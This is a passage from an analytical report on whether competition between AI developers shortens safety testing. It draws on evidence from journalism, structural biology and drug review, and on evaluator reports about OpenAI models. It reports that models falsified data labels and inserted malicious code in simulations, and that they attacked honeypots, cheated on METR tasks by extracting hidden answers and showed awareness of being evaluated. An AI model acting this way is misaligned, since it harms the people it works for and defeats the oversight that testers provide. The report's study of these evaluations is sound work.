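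This supports the critics of competition but not their explanation. These were daily newspapers, and most of the period came before the web, so a race to publish by the minute can't have done much of the damage. The papers had less money and therefore fewer reporters. Anyone who noticed the decline in quality could easily have blamed the race for scoops. Thin staffing can also have causes unrelated to rivals. In the Columbia Journalism Review (2018), Knobel wrote about journalists at the Denver Post who were fighting their hedge-fund owner over job cuts.

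Defenders of competition reply that people are more likely to arrive at the truth when they hear more points of view, an argument that Chicago Booth's *Truth in Media* outlines in introducing a review by the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro. Competition might weaken each newspaper and still give readers as a group more chances to catch a mistake, as viewers had on the morning of the health-care ruling. AI offers much less of this protection, because one developer's careful testing of its own model does nothing to fix a dangerous flaw in another's.

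### Separating rivalry from its usual companions

Big breaking stories tend to involve scarce facts, overstretched staff, instant publishing and many competitors, so it is easy to blame errors on whichever of these one already dislikes. *Measuring Falseness in News Articles based on Concealment and Overstatement* (2024), for example, attributes the unchecked copying of breaking news to excessive competition. But copying is also the cheapest way to fill a website, and an understaffed newsroom with no rivals might copy just as much.

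There is fairly good evidence that reporters with less time use fewer sources. The evidence on cross-checking is weaker, and the evidence that competition causes errors is weaker still. Cagé's comparison is the only one here in which the number of competitors changes, and she measured staff and content. No study here counted errors in a setting where the number of competitors changed but staff, technology and type of story stayed the same.

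Researchers could use strikes and computer failures to compare a news agency's accuracy with and without its main rival. Suppose the agency covers a hundred scheduled court rulings and official statistics a year, and the rival is off the air on ten of those days. The agency would still have the same reporters and software and be covering the same kinds of document. Researchers could check its first alerts against the documents, which would avoid relying on a source's opinion of what counts as an error. Unplanned failures would be the most useful, provided the journalists knew about them, because an agency can rearrange its staff ahead of a strike.

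Much of the data for such studies already exists. *NewsEdits* (2022) collects successive versions of news articles and identifies 14,301 corrections among the sentences outlets added to a sample of them. Corrections alone would be a poor measure of accuracy, because a careful outlet may publish more of them than a careless one, but researchers could check the first versions against official records.

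Outages are rare, though, so an experiment would settle the question sooner. Researchers could give working journalists long rulings they had never seen and ask for a one-line alert on each. Half the journalists would have a tight deadline and half a loose one. Within each half, some would work alone, and others would lose most of their fee if a competitor filed first. The loose-deadline group matters most, because any extra errors among those with a competitor would come from the rivalry rather than time pressure. If competition raised the share of wrong alerts from 10 to 15 per cent, the researchers would need about 700 alerts with a rival and 700 without for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. They would need rather more if each journalist wrote several.

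## What races and deadlines do to quality in science and drug review

Structural biologists, unlike journalists, have an agreed way to score finished work. They determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which other scientists use to understand diseases and design drugs. Since the late 1990s, nearly all journals have required them to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publishing it. The archive's software scores every structure on the same measures, and its records include when the team collected its data and deposited the structure. Two teams working on the same protein seek the same answer, so their speed and accuracy are easy to compare. Drug approvals allow a rougher comparison, because regulators record when they approved each drug and whether it later turned out to be dangerous.

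### Racing to solve a protein

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) begins with a model in which two scientists may be working on the same project, and neither knows how far along the other is. A scientist who works on the project for time m produces a result of quality Q(m), a share between 0 and 1 of the best possible result. More time always improves the result, but by less and less. The project's potential, P, measures how much other scientists want the answer. Whoever publishes first earns a larger share of the total value, P × Q(m), than whoever publishes second. Working another month therefore improves the paper but raises the risk of preemption, meaning that a rival publishes first.

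A project's potential multiplies the reward for every publication date by the same amount, so a scientist with no possible rival would spend as long on an important protein as on a minor one. Potential matters because scientists try harder to start a promising project, so each scientist working on one is more likely to have a rival and stops work sooner. If the model is right, the most important projects will be done least carefully as a result.

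To test this, Hill and Stein examined the first structure deposited for each of 20,434 proteins. Their quality score combines how detailed the X-ray data is, how well the proposed structure predicts data the scientist had set aside, and how much of the protein chain bends at implausible angles. They estimated each protein's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite the result, using only facts available beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it.

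Among ordinary university and company laboratories, proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60 per cent more likely to be in a race than proteins at the 10th, though the rise was only about four percentage points, from a base of 6 per cent. Scientists finished the structures of the more promising proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If the scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure into the bottom quarter.

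### Whether rivals caused the drop

Hill and Stein checked whether the quality gap exists because important proteins are harder to solve. When they adjusted for protein size, which predicts difficulty well, the gap shrank by only a tenth. The gap also remained when they compared projects led by the same senior scientist, so it doesn't arise just because careless people choose fashionable proteins.

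Hill and Stein's best comparison uses structural-genomics groups, publicly funded consortia that try to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other laboratories, so they have less to gain from being first. On unpromising proteins, the two kinds of laboratory did work of similar quality. Quality fell in both as the proteins became more promising, but it fell faster in the other laboratories. Subtracting the consortia's decline leaves a drop of 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition. They consider this estimate cautious because the consortia may also care a little about being first. The estimate assumes that promising proteins are harder to the same degree for both groups.

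The consortia also took over a year less, on average, to get from data to deposit, partly because they rarely wrote a paper. Elapsed time alone would be a misleading measure of care here, since the faster group was the more careful one.

A more direct test gives weaker support. Structures that turned out to have been in a race scored only about 0.02 standard deviations below others of similar complexity, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hill and Stein reply that the effect depends on how likely a scientist thought a rival was at the time, and that the record of actual races is a poor guide to that. This is reasonable, since most losing teams in the field don't anticipate the winner. Hill and Stein tried to avoid the problem by comparing human proteins, which attract more races, with proteins from other species. Scientists finished the human ones about two months sooner, and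 the quality of the work was 0.2 standard deviations lower. But that result shows the effect of competition only if human proteins don't differ in some other way that affects quality.

Hill and Stein therefore also ran an experiment in which they varied the chance of a rival at random. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with some early results. Some read that the chance of another team doing much the same work was below 10 per cent, and others that it was above 90 per cent. The first group expected to finish in 17 months and the second in 11. The second group also planned slightly less checking. Its score across six checks, including repeating key experiments and reviewing computer code, was 3.4 per cent lower, with drops of between 5 and 10 per cent for repeating experiments and running extra ones.

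Planned time fell by about a third, while planned checking fell by only about a thirtieth. Scientists may save most of the time elsewhere, or they may be reluctant to admit in a survey that they would skip a check. A larger version with 8,237 researchers across a range of fields gave similar results, although fewer than one in ten of those contacted replied. Journalism lacks an experiment like this, but this one measured only what people said they would do.

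### What the rush costs, and what the winner gets

Other teams later recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, but they usually had to grow new crystals and start almost from scratch. Suppose a team that could produce a good structure in a year rushes out a mediocre one in six months, and a second team then takes a year to produce the good one. The two teams have spent 18 months on work the first could have done in 12.

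Hill and Stein estimate that such repeats have cost between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars since the archive opened in 1971. They multiply a cost of 80,000 to 160,000 dollars per structure by the number of repeats, which is between about 19,000 and 55,000 depending on how a repeat is defined. To reach the upper figure, they count every repeat as a consequence of racing, including those that didn't improve on the original, so the lower end is easier to believe. The best version of a structure was also delayed, appearing on average 4.1 years after the first.

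The teams were rushing for a fairly modest reward. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examined 1,611 races in which both teams had deposited their structures before either became public. The losers' papers received 21 per cent fewer citations, which still gave them 44 per cent of the pair's total. Most of the difference arose because losers published in less prestigious journals. Scientists who came second also received about 20 per cent fewer citations to their later work. Teams beaten earlier in a project may have lost more, because top journals almost never accepted a paper submitted after a rival had published.

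Scientists expect much worse. Hill and Stein asked 822 of them to imagine they had just submitted a paper. The scientists put the chance of being beaten before publication at 27 per cent, while the archive's records suggest about 3 per cent. They expected the paper to lose 59 per cent of its citations if they were beaten.

Such beliefs could strongly affect how long scientists work on a paper before publishing. Suppose a scientist has an even chance of publishing first, and another month's work would reduce it to 40 per cent. If coming second reduces citations by 21 per cent, the extra month is worthwhile if it makes the paper at least 2.4 per cent better. If she believes the reduction is 59 per cent, the paper has to get about 9 per cent better, so overestimating the penalty might lead her to publish too early.

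### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had deadlines for reviewing drugs since 1992, though it has no rival that could approve a drug first. Drug companies pay fees that help fund its staff, and in return it is supposed to review nine in ten applications on time. The limit for ordinary drugs was originally 12 months and was later cut to 10. The limit for priority drugs is six months. Missing the targets could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars.

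In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA said it couldn't reproduce their numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter then admitted that his team had missed four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label, but said the FDA had missed many too.

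KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the figures before and after the correction:

| Share of drugs with a severe safety problem | Approved near the deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 14% | 3% |
| Revised study | 15% | 5% |

The gap remained, but the revised percentages represent only about 13 of 88 drugs and 11 of 226, so reclassifying four or five drugs would change the result considerably.

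In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with data on 337 drugs. They first showed that the deadlines changed the timing of FDA decisions. Once the deadlines existed, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, when the agency had already missed its target, the approval rate had fallen by a factor of about 12. Approvals did not peak in this way before 1992.

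They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others, adjusting for the disease, the company's experience and whether the drug had priority. The odds of a new black box warning were about 3.3 times as high for the deadline drugs, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high. The second figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of about 1.5 to 32 based on the paper's standard error.

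Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from work left until the end, especially writing the label that warns doctors about a drug's risks. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried that deadlines led the agency to "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Drugs under the deadline system were also less likely to go before a committee of outside advisers. It is less clear whether this was especially true just before the deadline, because only one of the two analyses found a statistically significant link.

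In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli found clear errors in the 2012 data and argued that the analysis had left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected the data and adjusted for more factors, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

An alternative explanation for Carpenter's results is that reviewers approve easy cases early and take until the deadline on troublesome drugs. However, the comparison group also includes drugs approved after the deadline, which presumably gave reviewers even more trouble. Consistent with Carpenter's results, *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* cites American and European studies in which drugs with accelerated or quicker approval had more safety problems later. But regulators often hurry a drug because patients have no good alternative, and they may knowingly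 accept more risk when they do. There is strong evidence that deadlines bunch decisions together, but whether they make drugs less safe remains unsettled.

### What carries over to AI testing

Hill and Stein expect racing to lower quality in other fields if competitors agree on which projects are promising, finishing second carries a penalty, and less time means worse work. AI developers seem to meet the first condition, since they mostly pursue the same abilities. They partly meet the third, because some of their testing depends on steady human effort.

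The second condition is more doubtful, because Fradkin's data suggested that AI companies lose little business when a rival releases a model. But the survey of scientists is a reason to think companies may rush anyway, if their executives greatly overestimate how much they would lose by coming second. Those executives have had far fewer races to learn from than structural biologists have.

If developers behave like the scientists, they will hurry most over models with new abilities, where testing matters most. Making quality visible may not be enough to prevent this. Quality fell in structural biology even though specialists can examine the deposited work, which is a partial counterexample to critics' argument that racing reduces checking when outsiders can't see how much was done. It is only partial because the archive didn't introduce its standard quality reports until 2013, and most of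 the structures in the study are older. Still, a developer might publish an honest account of a hasty evaluation and release its model before its rivals.

The FDA's experience suggests that competition may not explain every short test period. A launch date can act as a deadline even when no competitor is close, because the company has told customers and investors when to expect the model. The final tasks would then suffer most. For an AI developer, these are retesting the final version and writing the system card, much as the label comes last in drug review. Unlike the FDA's reviewers, who weren't selling the drugs they reviewed, a developer's own testers work for the company that profits from the launch.

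Neither field is much help in estimating the size of the effect in AI. A difference of 0.4 standard deviations in the quality of a protein structure can't be converted into a number of missed jailbreaks, and no archive scores AI evaluations on a common scale. A second team can solve a protein's structure again, but harm from a released model may be permanent. AI also has no equivalent of the structural-genomics groups. Every company building frontier models has rivals, so researchers can't compare its testing with that of a similar developer that isn't concerned with releasing first.

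## Whether AI developers' test periods have shrunk, and whether rivals are the cause

Nobody keeps an archive of the dates of AI evaluations, as structural biologists do for when a team collected its data and when it finished. The evidence on test periods comes from system cards, evaluators' reports and people who talked to newspapers, and most of it concerns OpenAI. Google, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, may have cut their testing by more or less than OpenAI did, but there is less evidence about them.

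### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Eight OpenAI staff and outside testers told the paper they had "just days" to evaluate new models, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in March 2023, and found worrying abilities only after two months. They had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was expected to release the following week.

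The sources also said that the tests had become less thorough. OpenAI had promised special tests for misuse such as making biological weapons. These tests involve training the model further on specialist data and hiring outside experts. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the company had run them only on older, less capable models. A developer short of time would drop this kind of test early, but a developer short of money might too.

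OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

Eight people with different jobs gave much the same account, which is good evidence that testing at OpenAI had become much quicker. But GPT-4 is an unusual starting point for the comparison, because OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, before ChatGPT had opened the consumer market, and nobody had tested a model like it. People looking for the same dangers in its successors knew where to start. If testers needed two months to learn how to bring out an ability, they might find it in the next model within days, though they would still need longer for an ability nobody had seen before.

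A year before the Financial Times report, OpenAI had already given its safety team little time to test GPT-4o, which launched in May 2024, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. The company sent out invitations to the launch party before the team ran the tests. "We basically failed at the process," one person said. The invitations suggest that managers had chosen the launch date first and expected the testing to be done by then.

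### What evaluators have reported since

METR's figures for 2025 don't show a steady decline in test periods. METR reported at the time that it received GPT-4.5 one week before the release in February. It had four weeks to test GPT-5, released in August, which is about the 20 business days that the European code of practice considers appropriate.

The figures for 2026 are less complete. METR (2026) lists the versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the information it received from OpenAI, but not how long it had them. The shortest recent test period on record is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see the model's written reasoning on only two of them.

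| Model | Release | Time testers had | Who reported it | Rival event nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Six months | Financial Times sources, in Jikguard | Anthropic's first Claude, same day |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | "Little time" | Windows Central | Google's developer conference, next day |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | One week | METR | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three days earlier |
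| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Under a week | Financial Times sources, in Jikguard | Gemini 2.5 Flash preview, next day |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Four weeks | METR | Claude Opus 4.1, two days earlier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026, after a limited preview | Not stated | METR | Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, same week |
| GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September 2026 | Three days | OpenAI, on Apollo's testing | Claude Mythos 5.1, same month |

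The figures in the third column don't establish a trend, because the testers differ. The GPT-4 figure comes from a mixed group of staff and outsiders, METR mostly measures how well a model works on its own, and Apollo looks for deception. The only like-for-like comparison in the table is between METR's two periods in 2025, and the second was four times as long. The Financial Times report came out between them. Bad publicity may have persuaded OpenAI to allow more time, as believers in the race to the top would expect, or OpenAI may have considered GPT-5 a more important model.

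Less evidence is available for other developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 evaluation reports that METR produced in partnership with developers, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. None covers a Gemini or Grok model, although other organisations may have tested those.

The list also has no entries between November 2025 and June 2026. During that gap, Anthropic published a 245-page card for Claude Mythos Preview, according to R&D World. A card that long shows that many people put in a lot of work, but its length doesn't show how many days outsiders had with the model.

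Gaps in METR's list don't necessarily mean that a developer refused access. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced that the organisation would assess each company's risks periodically instead of focusing on individual models. That may well be a better use of its staff, but it leaves fewer test periods to compare.

### How short access affected the tests

Apollo's three days testing Astra show which parts of an evaluation a short test period harms. In one test, the model had to label data for simulated research into the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 per cent), whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo then did 20,000 more runs with instructions that explained the harm false labels would cause, and Astra falsified none.

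Testers can evidently do tens of thousands of runs in three days if the developer gives them enough computing power. The number of runs mattered because, at a rate of 0.17 per cent, testers doing only 100 runs would have had an 84 per cent chance of finding no false labels.

Even so, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because time was limited and the model was aware of being tested. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41 per cent of samples at one setting and 51 per cent at a higher one. More time might have let Apollo build more convincing situations, though it wouldn't have made Astra less suspicious. Since Apollo itself cited the short period, this is a documented case of hurry making a test less informative, but nobody can say how much of the problem was due to time.

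New tests can reveal what a developer's own tests missed. In a simulated hacking exercise, OpenAI planted honeypots, which are tempting targets that a model isn't allowed to attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra went after none of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol had gone after them in 56 per cent of tests.

The UK AI Security Institute then built a different simulation, based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs, such as slipping harmful code into a project unrelated to its task. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs. The institute couldn't tell how much of this behavior was due to Astra suspecting that the targets were fake. Still, rerunning only the existing honeypots would have given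 Astra a perfect score.

Test results can be weak for reasons other than a short test period. METR tried to measure the longest tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It attributed the problem to the cheating rather than the schedule, though a longer test period might have given it time to repair its tasks.

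Developers also sometimes give testers a version of the model that differs from the released one. METR's copy of GPT-4.5 was an earlier checkpoint. Testing an early version usually leaves more time, but METR still had only a week. According to The Decoder, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff said in 2025 that it was bad practice to test checkpoints that the company was still changing. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. With GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, METR had the final checkpoint. It's well documented that testers have worked on earlier versions, but outsiders can only infer whether the differences ever hid a danger, because they would need results for both versions to find out.

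The evidence that test results arrive too late is mostly indirect. Sato mentioned in an online discussion of METR's evaluation that METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025. That was about three weeks after METR got access and six days before the launch. Six days might be enough to adjust a filter but probably not to retrain a model. Nothing METR reported about GPT-5 required either, so the short margin did no known harm.

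In one case, a late finding clearly led to a fix. The UK institute needed only hours to find universal jailbreaks, tricks that work on many different requests, for GPT-5.6's safeguards against hacking. OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. The US government had asked for a limited preview, which was underway at the time, so OpenAI had unusually long between giving the first users access and releasing the model to the public.

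### Late, missing and amended system cards

A system card published weeks after a model's release comes too late for people deciding at launch whether to use the model. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Both companies relied on how they had labeled their models, but a safety problem in Google's model would have affected customers whether or not it was called experimental, because they could already use it.

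A more recent case is Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI released in July 2026. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken California law by not publishing a transparency report with the model. The Center for AI Safety describes Grok 4.5 as months behind the best models, though second on one coding benchmark.

Without a model card, outsiders can't tell whether a developer tested carefully, and a developer that tested too little has the most to gain from not publishing one. Still, a missing card doesn't prove that the developer skipped its tests. Staff may have finished the testing but not the writing, or the company may not want rivals to see its results.

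Developers also publish cards on time and then change them. OpenAI released its card for Astra on 3 September 2026. Six days later it added an explanation of which alignment tests it had constructed after training and how the honeypot test related to that training. On 22 September it corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had configured the test wrongly. People make mistakes like this with or without time pressure, and a company that publishes corrections may be more careful than one that publishes none. Still, customers who read the card on launch day had less information about one of OpenAI's main safety claims than those who waited a week.

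### The resignation of David Robinson

David Robinson led the work on OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches and left the company after three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

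He also objected to OpenAI's iterative deployment, which he called trial and error. He wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures" that grow in scale as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes these passages and reports that he cited the breach of Hugging Face as an example. OpenAI responded that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

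Robinson was well placed to judge because a safety report is one of the last things a company finishes before a launch, so its lead writer sees which results are in and which are missing. Unlike the Financial Times' sources, he gave his name, and his criticism reflects on work he led. Even averaged over his whole time at the company, 12 launches come to one every three and a half months. If OpenAI had spaced them evenly and tested each model for six months, as it did GPT-4, it would have been testing two at once about 70 per cent of the time.

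Robinson's account is good evidence that OpenAI moves faster than a senior safety employee thought wise, but it is weaker evidence about why. A broken culture doesn't necessarily mean that a rival caused OpenAI to cut a test period short. If OpenAI prefers to release a model and learn from what goes wrong, it might do so even without competitors.

### Whether rivals set the pace

The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition, saying OpenAI wanted to keep up with companies such as Meta, Google and xAI, as SpaceXAI's AI business was then called. They were close to the work, but testers don't usually attend the meetings where executives choose a launch date. One of them also gave a slightly different reason, which Windows Central quotes: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." Demand could shorten testing even at a company with no rivals, because it would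 still lose a week's sales by testing for another week.

Launch dates give the critics only weak support. Nearly every model in the table came out within days of a rival's release, but when releases are this frequent, some will coincide by chance. If three rivals each release a notable model about every six weeks, at random, a developer that ignores them still has a 39 per cent chance of launching within three days of a rival's release. The longest test period in the table, for GPT-4, ended on the day Anthropic released its first Claude. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both came out two or three days after a new Claude model, yet METR had one week with GPT-4.5 and four with GPT-5.

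The timing of GPT-4o's launch is more suspicious, because OpenAI announced the model the day before Google's annual developer conference. Google had published the date months in advance, so OpenAI almost certainly knew about the conference when it chose that week. That notice also gave OpenAI time to start testing earlier. The party invitations are evidence that a fixed launch date left less time for testing. It is reasonable to guess that OpenAI fixed the date because of Google.

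In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 two weeks after Anthropic published its card for Mythos Preview, as R&D World notes. Anthropic had decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK institute's tests suggested the two models were similarly capable at cyberattacks. Two weeks is too short to train a model in response to a rival's, but long enough to bring forward the launch of one that is nearly ready. The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI did that.

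Government decisions at least partly explain why so many models became available in the first half of July 2026. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after the US government lifted its restrictions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1 followed in the week of 9 July. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first, so officials influenced the timing of two of the four models, although the dates alone would suggest that all four companies were racing.

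OpenAI has reacted openly to a rival at least once. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had done well, Sam Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other projects. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later. Press reports said the company had brought the launch forward, but OpenAI said the model had been in development for months and that the code red wasn't why it came out that week. The episode leaves little doubt that a competitor can change what OpenAI's staff work on, but it would be evidence about safety testing only if someone could show that OpenAI dropped or shortened particular tests to release the model earlier.

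Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, but that pace doesn't by itself show that it tested each model for less time. A company that starts testing a new model every two weeks, and tests each for eight weeks, can release one every two weeks while having four in testing at any time. It would need about four times as many testers as a company that handled one model at a time. Outside testing organisations can't expand that quickly, and several developers want to use the same ones, so a rapid series of releases probably strains external testing more than internal testing.

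None of this rules out competition as a cause. The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's work hurried because they thought a rival might exist, whether or not one did. Executives could likewise keep every test period short out of a general fear of being beaten, and the length of each period would then be unrelated to any particular rival's launch.

### Explanations that don't need a rival

Developers now release models in smaller steps, and a small step may need less testing. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it had already concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose certain serious risks. METR judged the new model "a low-risk incremental improvement" that had a 50% success rate on tasks of about 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. Repeating six months of work for a model like that would waste time that testers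 could spend examining something new.

But small steps add up. Seven months later, METR's most conservative figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was about four times as high, though METR didn't much trust that figure. A developer that compares each model only with the one before could approve a long series of small increases without anyone considering the total. Small steps also can't explain Astra's three-day test period. OpenAI called the model "a significant step up in cyber capabilities", and it was the first to reach the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. If developers matched the test period to the size of the step, Apollo should have had more time with Astra than evaluators had with earlier models.

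Automation explains more, since Apollo could not have completed so many runs in three days if people had marked the answers by hand. But Apollo found its results inconclusive, and Kinniment and colleagues report that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure, so automation seems to have sped up the part of the work that was already easy to speed up.

Developers may also have moved some of their testing to earlier stages. Before OpenAI's staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass new alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use. The company also monitored everything Astra did with software tools, and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Apollo's three days were therefore a small part of Astra's testing, so an outsider's test period isn't the whole evaluation. But the earlier testing doesn't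 explain why outsiders did so little of the total, since OpenAI could have included them at those stages too.

OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, yet an outside tester still got three days. Perhaps OpenAI used the extra weeks to change the model, so that a near-final version existed only at the end. It had also tightened security around Astra by encrypting checkpoints and restricting access, which may have made it slower to share the model. Both explanations are guesses, but they fit the delay better than a last-minute rush to beat a rival.

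Short test periods are documented for several OpenAI models, and Apollo's verdict on Astra documents that at least one evaluation was less informative as a result. The claim that the whole industry has cut its testing is an inference from one company. The claim that rivals caused the cuts is also an inference. Testers' own accounts and what is known about hurry in other fields support it, but no published decision shows a developer dropping a test because a competitor was about to launch.

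### What developers would have to disclose

A developer could settle much of this with a short table in each system card. It would show when each outside tester received the model, which version they received, how much testing time the developer originally promised them, when they reported serious findings, and every change to the planned launch date. None of this would help a rival build a better model, although a company might not want to reveal how often it changes its plans.

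Suppose the card for a future model showed that the developer promised an evaluator 15 days but gave it six, and that management brought the launch forward the morning after a rival's announcement. That would be far stronger evidence that the rival caused the cut than any pair of launch dates. If the developer had promised only six days from the start, that week's announcement would not explain the short test, and the remaining question would be why the company thought six days was enough. Records of a few dozen releases from several developers would show whether test periods tend to shrink after a rival makes a surprise announcement.

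A developer could check whether it matters that testers have an earlier version by running the same small set of tests on that version and the final one, then publishing both scores. For refusals and jailbreaks, this would take computing power but few people. If the scores rarely differed, that would be some evidence for OpenAI's claim that checkpoints are nearly identical to final models.

Dates and scores wouldn't show why a company shortened its testing. Executives rarely announce that they cut testing because of a competitor, and they might not admit it even to themselves. Internal messages about changing a release date would be better evidence, and a regulator with the power to request them could read them in confidence.

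When the Financial Times published its report, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo complained that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. California now requires transparency reports, but a company can describe a model's abilities in one without disclosing how long anyone tested it.

Evaluators could publish the dates of their access if their contracts let them. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the report. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. A careful developer would lose almost nothing by agreeing to let every evaluator state when its access began and ended,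 whatever else the evaluator had to keep secret.

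## Whether developers hold a model back when rivals are close

Companies that write safety frameworks have had to decide whether their rules should still apply when a rival ignores them. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept the option to proceed in that case, but both slowed down in 2026, mostly for a few weeks at a time.

### Rules that allow for rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system. The case for this is clearest with misuse. Suppose a rival releases a model that will help anybody break into company networks, and OpenAI has a model that is about as good at this but needs another month of work on its safeguards. Criminals can already get help from the rival's model, so waiting the extra month would prevent little crime, and OpenAI would lose honest customers.

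The argument is weaker if the two models aren't interchangeable. A criminal banned by the rival could turn to OpenAI, and OpenAI's model might complete a step that the rival's model fails at. The argument hardly works for models that might act against their developer's wishes. A rival's model breaking out of its sandbox doesn't make OpenAI's model less likely to break out too, and two escapes could do more damage than one.

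The clause also leaves the decision to a company that wants to release its model. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful could set the standard for the rest, because its release would allow the others to relax their own requirements. OpenAI may change its clause, since it was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

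Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It dropped the commitment in February 2026, with competitors "blazing ahead". The reasoning is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will build the most powerful models instead. That is a good reason to keep going only if the company is more careful than its rivals and the pause would be long enough to make it fall behind.

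The objection is that a commitment to pause is most useful when competitors are racing ahead, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. In Shahanaghi's model of news, even a monopolist does better if it can commit in advance. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. In February, holding a model back became voluntary for Anthropic, which had previously been required to do so, though only by its own policy.

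Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, and believes that AI can be built safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders can't tell what evidence would change his mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

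### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

The companies held models back at different stages in 2026. A pause in training delays models that may be months from release, while a cancelled launch keeps a finished model from customers but may still let the company use it internally.

| Company | What it held back | When | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, after the Hugging Face break-in in July | To secure its training systems and extend monitoring |
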